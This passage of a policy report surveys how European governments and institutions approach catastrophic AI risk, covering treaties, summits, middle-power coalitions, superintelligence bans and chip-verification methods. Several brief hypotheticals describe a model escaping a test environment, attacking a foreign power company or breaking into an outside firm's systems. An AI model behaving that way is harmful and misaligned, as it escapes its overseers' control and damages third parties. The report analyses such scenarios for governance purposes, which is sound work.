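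Two days later, standing beside Pope Leo XIV, Macron called for an international organisation for AI. According to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), he wanted to prevent a few people from controlling the best models and humanity from losing control of AI. These aims can conflict, because giving more countries access to a powerful model makes control less concentrated but creates more opportunities to steal or misuse the model. An organisation that tested models and gave approved users access might serve both aims, but Macron would have to say which takes priority when they conflict.

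Macron's proposal found support on the left. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the presidential candidate of La France insoumise, said Macron had "made the right choice". Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed yearly meetings of leaders and experts, modelled on those for climate change, and a French authority that would test AI systems before they went on sale. This authority would go much further than France's present testing institute, which has no power over developers. But under EU law the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so that law would probably have to change before a French authority could cover frontier models.

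This agreement is wider than in June, when French politicians mostly talked about dependence. It is too early to tell how much their parties' policies have changed. A world authority is easy for politicians preparing for the 2027 presidential election to support while its powers are undefined.

### Germany's industry and its security agencies

German governments have usually discussed AI as a way to keep manufacturers competitive. In July 2025 the current government set a goal of using AI to generate a tenth of the country's economic output by 2030. That November Germany and France jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules affect machine makers and medical-device companies far more than frontier developers, so the request is weak evidence of how Germany sees catastrophic risk.

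The cybersecurity office, BSI, pays more attention to the models themselves. Since 2023 its guidance for companies and public authorities has described how language models can make mistakes, help criminals write malicious software, or be manipulated through their inputs. The guidance covers some of the skills behind mass-casualty misuse, but it is mostly practical security advice to help organisations use models safely. A model that one organisation can use safely might still be dangerous in someone else's hands.

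Germany's new AI safety institute may combine the two approaches, because its staff come from both BSI and a market regulator. It could spend its time helping German companies comply with the law if industry sets its priorities, or become a partner for British testers of frontier models if the security agencies set them.

### Smaller and less vocal governments

Spain set up a national AI supervisor early and brokered the 2023 compromise. Brokering is part of holding the presidency, though, so it does not prove that the Spanish government was especially worried about catastrophe. Italy signed the joint paper against binding rules, although it had no developer comparable to Mistral. Its 2025 AI law deals mainly with subjects such as healthcare, employment, deepfakes and children's use of AI. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni has called for global rules on AI.

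The Dutch government has concentrated on security. It hosted an international conference on military AI in 2023, and it justifies its export controls on ASML by the military uses of advanced chips. The Nordic governments differ among themselves. In 2023 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, read parliament a speech partly written by ChatGPT and called the technology fascinating and frightening. The same year, Norway announced a billion kroner for AI research, including research on AI's social effects. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked the EU in 2025 to pause the AI Act because the technical standards were not ready.

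No government in Finland, Ireland or Poland has taken a prominent position on extinction like Sunak's, and the three countries' AI policies don't show how worried their governments are about catastrophe. Finland is known for free public courses on AI, Ireland's strategy encourages businesses and public services to adopt AI, and Poland has paid for models that work well in Polish.

### How EU institutions talk about human-level AI

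In 2017, long before ChatGPT, the European Parliament acknowledged in a resolution on robots that AI might surpass human intelligence in the long term. The first draft also mentioned the survival of the human species, but the final text omitted this. In April 2023, twelve members of the Parliament working on the AI Act called for a world summit on very powerful AI. They were responding to the "pause" letter, which they considered unnecessarily alarmist, though they shared some of its concerns.

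In her annual address to the Parliament in September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the same experts' statement about the risk of extinction as Sunak. Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whose interests such language serves and warns that it can distract officials from more immediate harms. That is a good reason to check who is making a claim, but an interested party can still be right. The AI Act also deals with both immediate and catastrophic harms, since national authorities supervise most hiring software and the Commission supervises the most capable models.

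In May 2025 von der Leyen spoke about human-level AI again, saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this in 2026. Dozens of researchers asked her to withdraw the remark because the evidence behind it included statements by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Negele and colleagues also point to the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards artificial general intelligence.

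She made the remark at a conference on the EU budget, and the Action Plan proposed new computing centres. The Commission was using the prospect of human-level AI mainly as a reason to invest. It could have used the same prospect to argue for a larger AI Office, which suggests that believing in rapid progress does not by itself make an institution cautious.

People who work on EU policy disagree about how well officials understand the danger. The Europe 2031 scenario portrays Commission managers as unable to take fast AI progress seriously. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Schaefer that this was unfair and that Commission staff had "a strong understanding of the technology". In autumn 2026, the AI Office asked whether models could break out of test environments, which supports Verdi's view, at least for the officials who enforce the AI Act.

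### The Holy See

The Holy See is outside the group of states this report treats as Europe, but it has taken a clearer position than many of them. In a January 2025 note on AI, published under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments reported researchers' fears that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival and said the danger deserved serious attention.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching, dates from May 2026 (Newsweek, *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, November 2026). In October, Leo told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that the world needed institutions to apply ethical principles it already knew (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists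 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026).

Leo bases his call for limits on human dignity and responsibility, so it does not depend on how likely extinction is. That may make his position easier for sceptics to accept, but it gives less guidance on practical questions, such as how dangerous a model must be before a regulator stops it. The Holy See has no AI market or suppliers to withhold, so it can influence frontier AI only by persuading others.

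### Why do governments differ?

The wish to protect a national AI company explains part of the 2023 dispute, but Italy sided with France and Germany without having such a company. Macron now warns about losing control of AI, even though Mistral is worth far more than it was in 2023. He may believe that stricter international rules would mostly burden American developers. His response to a proposed rule that would delay Mistral's next model would better show how much protecting the company influences his position.

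Researchers who worry about extinction have probably mattered more in Britain. Oxford and Cambridge had centres studying such risks before most governments had heard of them, and Google DeepMind brought many AI researchers to London. The AI Security Institute now gives some of these experts direct access to the prime minister, and Burnham quoted its letter when he explained his change of tone. But expert advice has not determined what ministers do. Sunak, for example, accepted the warnings but rejected legislation.

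Defence priorities explain some exceptions in the AI Act better than they explain its rules for models. Csernatoni describes how governments secured the freedom to use AI for surveillance on national-security grounds, although Parliament had wanted to ban most remote facial recognition. The Act also excludes military uses. France has said that machines should never decide to kill, but CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* points out that France's 2025 declaration on the subject is not binding. A government that wants its army to be free to use AI can still support strict testing of commercial models, as Britain's support for its institute suggests.

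Public opinion explains the changes over time poorly. The share of Britons who named AI as a likely cause of extinction barely changed between 2023 and August 2025, while the British government went from quoting warnings of extinction to leaving them out. Public worry and official warnings then both increased in 2026, so it is difficult to say which influenced the other.

The incidents of summer 2026 better explain the latest change in France, because Barrot gave them as his reason. In Britain, Burnham cited cyberattacks, the institute's advice and talks with developers. Both governments became more worried after specific events and new evidence, although neither country's AI industry had changed much in those few months.

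### When does concern change what a government does?

Sunak's concern about catastrophic risk changed British policy. He gave it as his reason for building a public testing institute at a time when only the developers were testing their models. He also hoped that a reputation for safe AI would attract jobs and investment, but a government interested only in jobs would have had little reason to pay for tests of whether models could help people make biological weapons. The institute gave Britain a new way to influence developers, and OpenAI later repaired safeguards because of its findings.

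Burnham has described a more immediate danger than Sunak did but has not yet legislated. He announced a Cabinet committee that he will chair and £500 million for frontier testing and cyber-defence, and he offered the institute's help to companies and other countries. He did not announce a law that would let ministers demand a model or halt its release, although twelve days earlier a parliamentary committee had listed the powers they lacked.

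Burnham may still propose a law, since only nine days had passed between his warning and 9 December. But he has reasons to wait, because a law could disrupt his attempt to broker an agreement with Washington, and developers might respond by delaying the release of models in Britain. For now, if the White House again asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold a new model from British testers, Burnham could complain but could not require the companies to hand it over.

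## What can Europe achieve through alliances and diplomacy?

European governments take part in almost every international forum on AI, but none of these forums can make OpenAI or DeepSeek change a model. The only binding treaty is not yet in force, and everything else depends on voluntary promises. Some researchers therefore want Europe to bargain alongside other middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea and Canada, which have significant resources but do not host the leading AI developers. Europe could also help the United States and China keep an agreement they make with each other.

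### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain about violations of their rights, and consider banning uses that are incompatible with those rights. Each government reports on its progress within two years of joining, but the treaty does not provide for fines.

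The treaty's exemptions cover much of what matters for catastrophic risk. Governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. For private companies, each government may apply the treaty's rules or take "other appropriate measures".

The convention also exempts research on unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The AI Act's research exemption has no such general exception. A test in which a model breaks into an outside company's systems and reads personal data could therefore come under the convention, if the country where it happened had ratified it.

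So far only the EU has ratified the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on 15 May 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. China has not signed. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, and none of its 27 countries has signed separately, so for now the three would have to come from countries such as the United Kingdom and Norway.

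Ratification adds little to what the EU already requires of developers, because the EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. Once in force, the treaty would oblige its parties to exchange information about serious AI risks, including those found in research. Its preamble allows for further agreements on specific issues. Such an agreement could cover frontier models, but it would need to deal with the security exemption first.

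### The G7 code, the testing network and the United Nations

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom are members of the G7, and the EU takes part. The code asks developers to test their models, report incidents and protect model weights, much as the EU's Code of Practice does, but it is not backed by law. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own accounts of how they follow the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OECD does not audit these accounts, and a company can stop reporting without a penalty.

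The network of government testing institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is more technical. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members compare methods and run joint tests, which can show whether two institutes get the same result from the same model. But no member has to share its access to a model with the others. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold models from British testers, Britain had no right under the network to object.

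Schwab and colleagues found that none of the safety and evaluation institutes in the twenty jurisdictions they studied has enforcement powers. They suggest that governments could fix this before they agree on which AI capabilities to prohibit, by attaching legal consequences to tests they already run. For example, Japan and France could each decide, without waiting for a treaty, what a developer must do after a failed test.

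In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies after negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which publishes a yearly assessment but does not recommend policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers. The resolution set its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI, and neither can bind anyone. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 but lost 117 to 2. Europe can win such votes easily, but they do not oblige American developers to do anything.

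### The AI summits and the refusals in Paris

Britain started a series of AI summits in 2023. ECFR calls it the only platform that has included both the United States and China from the beginning.

| Summit | Main government document | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Signed | Signed | Signed |
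| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' statement on identifying severe risks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed | Signed |

In Paris, about 60 countries signed the statement, including France, Germany and India. The United States did not sign, and Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain also declined. Its government said it agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address national security. Some critics suspected that Britain also wanted to stay close to Washington, which British officials denied. The statement barely addressed catastrophic risk, so refusing to sign it was not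 a rejection of safety work.

Companies made the most specific promises in the summit series. In Seoul, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own level, and nobody can enforce the promise. But European regulators could build on the safety frameworks that companies published to keep it.

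The large declarations got wider support as they asked for less. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which placed no duties on developers. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, so a European government will again have influence over the agenda. It could ask for something small that outsiders can check, such as a public list of the models each developer gave to government testers before release.

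### What would a middle-power coalition bring together?

The case for a coalition starts from the fact that no middle power can build everything AI needs, but several make things that the leading developers or their suppliers would struggle to replace.

| Member | Asset | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands and Germany | Lithography machines, with their mirrors and lasers | Makers of the most advanced chips |
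| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors | Nvidia and other chip designers |
| Japan | Chipmaking materials, production equipment and robots | Chip factories and manufacturers |
| United Kingdom | Experience of testing frontier models | Developers and other governments |
| Canada | AI researchers and energy | Developers and data-centre companies |
| India | Software engineers and a very large number of users | Developers that want to grow |
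| EU | A large single market and public purchasing | Companies selling AI products |

Some of these assets are easier to replace than others. The American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory, while ASML has no competitor in EUV machines. A coalition's main advantage is that Washington would find it harder to punish many countries than one. If the Netherlands imposed restrictions alone, the United States could concentrate all its pressure there.

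Proposals differ on how to use these assets. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea build AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other places where buyers care about security and legal control as well as price. Governments would commit part of their purchasing in advance and open these contracts to each other's suppliers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchasing. Reserving 1 per cent of that for such systems would create contracts worth €20 billion a year, as much as the EU hopes to raise from private investors for all its AI gigafactories.

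Brookings proposes starting with one project, built around Noetra, a Japanese effort to develop AI models for robots that is backed by 44 companies and organisations. Brookings cites Airbus as a precedent because it had its own budget, a clear responsibility to deliver aircraft, and customers with binding orders. By contrast, Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, wrote standards for years without producing a competitor to the American cloud companies. Even if Noetra succeeded, it would still depend partly on Washington, because its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

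The Brookings plan rejects using lithography or memory chips as a threat, but still expects the United States to react badly, perhaps with tighter conditions on chips or new tariffs on semiconductors.

ECFR recommends that the EU use the threat. The EU would offer lithography, industrial data and manufacturing capacity in return for compute and access to the best models, and would try to stop developers from selling Europe downgraded versions. ECFR thinks that if the EU became important enough, it might even get the United States and China to accept minimum rules at the AI summits. Because the EU would act alone, it would not have to coordinate with Japan and South Korea, but it would also face any retaliation alone.

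The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) takes a position between the two. For *AI Preparedness*, seven of its staff scored more than forty policies on how well they would work in five possible futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that improve themselves. One of the twenty policies they kept is a partnership with the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. The partners would start with shared safety principles, then fund research together, and later negotiate jointly over chips. They would also coordinate their purchases so that an AI company could not extract a different concession from each. CFG expects the partnership to help less if AI progress becomes very fast, because diplomacy would be too slow.

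The Brookings plan seems the most likely to survive, because its members would gain contracts even if American policy stayed the same, but it would do the least to change how OpenAI or Anthropic train their models. ECFR's plan directly targets the developers and their governments, but it depends on the EU carrying out threats that would hurt its own companies.

### Why would a member stay?

The United States could offer each member of a coalition a separate deal. Suppose the coalition demands early access to new American models, and success would be worth $4 billion a year to South Korea. The coalition has a 60 per cent chance of success with South Korea and 40 per cent without it. The United States offers South Korea tariff relief worth $2 billion a year if it leaves.

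If South Korea would share in the coalition's success even after leaving, its expected loss from leaving is:

(0.6 − 0.4) × $4 billion = $0.8 billion

It should take the $2 billion. Every other member can make the same calculation, so the coalition could collapse even if all of them would be better off staying together. If only members got access, leaving would cost South Korea its whole expected benefit:

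0.6 × $4 billion = $2.4 billion

Now it should stay, unless Washington raises its offer.

Brookings proposes a rule of this kind. Countries would get shared computing capacity, common models and access to each other's public contracts only as long as they contributed. They could still work with American or Chinese companies, but could not divert shared assets to them. Large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so no single government could dominate or block the group. ECFR and CFG do not propose a comparable rule, although CFG acknowledges that the partners differ in their priorities and in their relationships with the two great powers.

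A coalition can withhold access and contracts from countries that leave, but not safety. If it persuaded Anthropic to delay a dangerous model, a country that had left would be just as safe as one that had stayed. Washington could therefore more easily break up a coalition formed only to reduce catastrophic risk. Members might hold together better if they combined safety demands with benefits they could deny to anyone who left.

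### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most ambitious proposal comes from Conjecture, an AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI. They want middle powers to stop every country from developing artificial superintelligence, without waiting for the United States or China to agree. Members of the proposed treaty would restrict exports of AI hardware to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed agreed limits on AI research, all members would jointly impose penalties, rising from sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, the treaty would recognise a right of self-defence.

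The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. The EU and the United Kingdom together have about a fifth of world GDP, so Europe could almost meet the first condition alone. The second is much harder, because the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have only about 735 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population. Adding India would bring the group to about 27 per cent. Without India, it would need several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The treaty would therefore depend less on the EU than on the governments of these populous countries, which may care more about getting AI than about stopping it.

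The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, instead proposes an agreement that relies on the United States and China to lead, with limits on training and inspections based on tracking chips. MIRI's *Summary* describes fifteen articles. The first bans the development of superintelligence and requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against countries that do not join. Another allows sanctions and, if these fail, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) considers the plan technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledges that the political will does not exist.

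The MIRI design needs fewer countries to agree, but it needs the United States and China, which have the most to give up. The Conjecture and ControlAI version would require European states to threaten an ally that protects them. Either treaty could also lead to war if a great power believed it was about to win the AI race and ignored the penalties.

The word "superintelligence" has become harder to use in a treaty. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) reports that Washington has been asking its partners to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American executive order of 29 September gives the two terms the same meaning. Under that definition, a ban on superintelligence would cover all AI, including spam filters, so negotiators would have to define which capabilities are forbidden. Bello wants Canada and the EU to jointly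 demand information about unreleased models. This is a much smaller request than a ban, and the information would help to show whether anyone was close to breaking one.

### The case against using middle powers as a lever

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht says he thinks outsiders can no longer influence how the United States develops AI. In his view, AI rules now attract too much political attention to spread quietly, and developers could ask the American government to retaliate if a European rule became a real burden. He expects even less from the United Nations, which has no power over a major state that refuses to cooperate.

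Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. American supporters of AI safety have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European rules, and public plans to constrain the United States make treaties harder to negotiate. Safety advocates in the middle powers lose credibility when they ask governments to use their limited influence on a global cause. He thinks the Conjecture and ControlAI plan openly sets out what a halt would take, but could not win support because each member would gain so much by defecting. He would rather have middle powers defend themselves against misuse and protect their economies.

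His advice is good for some dangers. Better cyber-defence in Germany helps Germans whatever the US government decides, and preparing for pandemics could limit the damage from an AI-designed virus. But reducing the risk of losing control of a model still requires influencing its developer.

Schwab and colleagues answer part of the critique with their survey of laws. Most of the rules they found already deal with how people use AI, so the twenty jurisdictions are largely doing what Leicht recommends. They also report a related argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that real coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can take on the work. If so, a testing network that looks weak today might still be worth keeping.

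The evidence since Leicht wrote is mixed. OpenAI repaired safeguards after British tests, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave documents to the European Commission, so Britain and the EU still have some influence. But complying required little of the companies. A Commission order to withdraw an important model would better test his argument that enforcement stops when it requires large sacrifices.

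The history of middle powers gives another reason for doubt. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, argues that these countries lack the shared ideology that a lasting movement needs. A limited agreement on testing or chips may need less shared ideology. Chatham House is more hopeful in *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), arguing that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together. In a later article, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), it calls for Britain to lead the effort.

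Leicht does support one kind of coalition, in which a group of allied democracies builds its own frontier models. In an interview with Reed, he estimated that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or about a sixth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that the same countries should first pool their chokepoints and use them to bargain for access to American models. This would cost far less, but it brings back the problem of keeping the members together.

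Forethought, a research group, argues that the United States needs help from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to stay ahead of China, and that they should give it in return for good terms. Washington would probably welcome such an offer more than a threat. However, a deal would tie Europe to the American side of the race, and a faster American programme could increase catastrophic risk unless the terms covered safety.

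### Pax Silica

Europe has already joined a group that favours the American side. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. Britain was one of the first signatories. Brookings reports that the EU joined in late June 2026, after initial opposition from France, and counts 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea.

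By sharing supplies, the group could reduce one of Europe's worst weaknesses, its exposure to Chinese restrictions like those on rare earths and Nexperia's chips. But Washington convenes the group, whose aims include competing with China.

Washington may also want to limit which other initiatives Pax Silica members can join. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, described in detail by Brookings, which says that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target seems to be a new Chinese-led organisation, which Kazakhstan joined while also signing Pax Silica, but the wording is broad enough to cover a European project with Japan and South Korea. It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter.

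The EU could test early how much independence Pax Silica allows by starting a small joint project with Japan, such as shared safety tests, and telling Washington that the project does not conflict with the group. If the United States objected even to that, Europe would learn how little independence the group allows before spending much money.

### What does China propose, and does Europe talk to it?

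China has promoted its own plans for governing AI since October 2023, when President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls for a strong role for the United Nations and equal rights for countries to develop AI, and it opposes blocs that exclude others from the technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It began work in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to Brookings.

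These plans appeal to countries that fear being left out, and US and Dutch chip controls make that fear reasonable. The plans are less specific about limits on China's own developers. But China does recognise some of the same dangers as Europe. It signed the Bletchley declaration, and its national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control as a risk.

The EU and China discussed AI at their High-Level Digital Dialogue in Beijing in September 2023. France went further in May 2024, when Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI that supported international cooperation on its risks. Neither meeting produced a commitment that would change how a Chinese developer tests a model. Trade disputes, rare earths and China's support for Russia have since taken up much of Europe's diplomacy with China.

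Europe could raise a narrow subject with China on which both have something to gain. Their safety testers could exchange methods for checking whether a model helps with biological weapons before its developer publishes the weights. Neither side would have to reveal its most advanced work, and the exchange could also involve Chinese developers that the Commission struggles to reach through the AI Act.

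### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China are discussing AI without Europe. Chatham House noted that the two governments made statements about AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. After another summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. The announcement used the term "super intelligence", which can mean any AI under the new American definition.

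Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not specify them. According to Catherine Thorbecke's article *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

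An incident channel could be valuable even without further rules. Suppose an American model escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power company. Without a warning, Beijing might think the American government had ordered the attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation, which was also the purpose of the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. But a European power company could be attacked in the same way, and Europe has no place in the channel. As a realistic first request, Europe could ask both governments to pass on warnings about incidents that affect European networks.

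### Could Europe mediate, host or verify?

Mediation is the least promising role for Europe. A mediator helps most when two sides cannot talk directly, but Trump and Xi met repeatedly in 2026. Britain has offered to act as an "honest broker", and Macron wants an international organisation for AI. However, China has little reason to regard Europe as neutral, because Britain and the EU have both joined Pax Silica and most European states rely on American military protection.

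Hosting talks between the United States and China is an easier role for Europe. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Switzerland is outside the EU and NATO, has long experience hosting such meetings and will host the next AI summit. A host can choose when to invite other countries and experts, but it has little influence over what two great powers agree in private.

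Europe could contribute more to verification, which means checking that each side keeps its promises. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals worth about $10 million, lists this as a possible role for middle powers. CFG argues that the United States and China distrust each other too much to check each other's compliance, so they need a third party such as Europe, and it recommends work on three technologies.

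The first would show where chips are. A trusted computer sends a chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds limits the distance:

300,000 kilometres a second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

If a chip responds quickly enough to a computer in Frankfurt, it cannot be in China. This location check works only if each chip contains a secret key that its owner cannot copy to another machine, and it does not show what the chip is doing.

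The second technology is a log of training runs that nobody can secretly change. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry would make all the later codes wrong. An inspector could then check how much computation a company had recorded, but the company might still hide a whole data centre. The third, secure multi-party computation, lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. Two governments could use it to check that their combined training computation stayed below a limit without revealing their individual totals.

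CFG overstates the need for a third party. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply, but under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles their inspectors visited each other's bases. AI does give outsiders a stronger role in one respect, because an inspector with access to a model's weights might be able to steal them, whereas an inspector could not take a missile away. American and Chinese developers could therefore both prefer a Swiss inspector to one from the other's country.

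Smaller European countries have prepared for this kind of work before. In 1976 a Swedish proposal led to an international group of scientists who studied how to detect secret nuclear tests from seismic measurements, and Norwegian researchers played a leading part in it. Governments agreed on a complete ban on nuclear tests only in 1996, but by then they had a tested way to monitor it. The organisation that does this monitoring is in Vienna, although the ban has still not entered into force.

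Europe could do the same for AI by funding chip-location and record-keeping systems now and testing them in its own data centres. It would need Nvidia, and eventually Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, to build the necessary features into their chips. Switzerland might be a better base for the inspectors than Brussels, with British and EU experts helping to develop the tests. This would not persuade Washington and Beijing to limit AI. But if they decided to after a serious accident, they might have only weeks to agree on how to check each other, and would be more likely to use a system that already worked.
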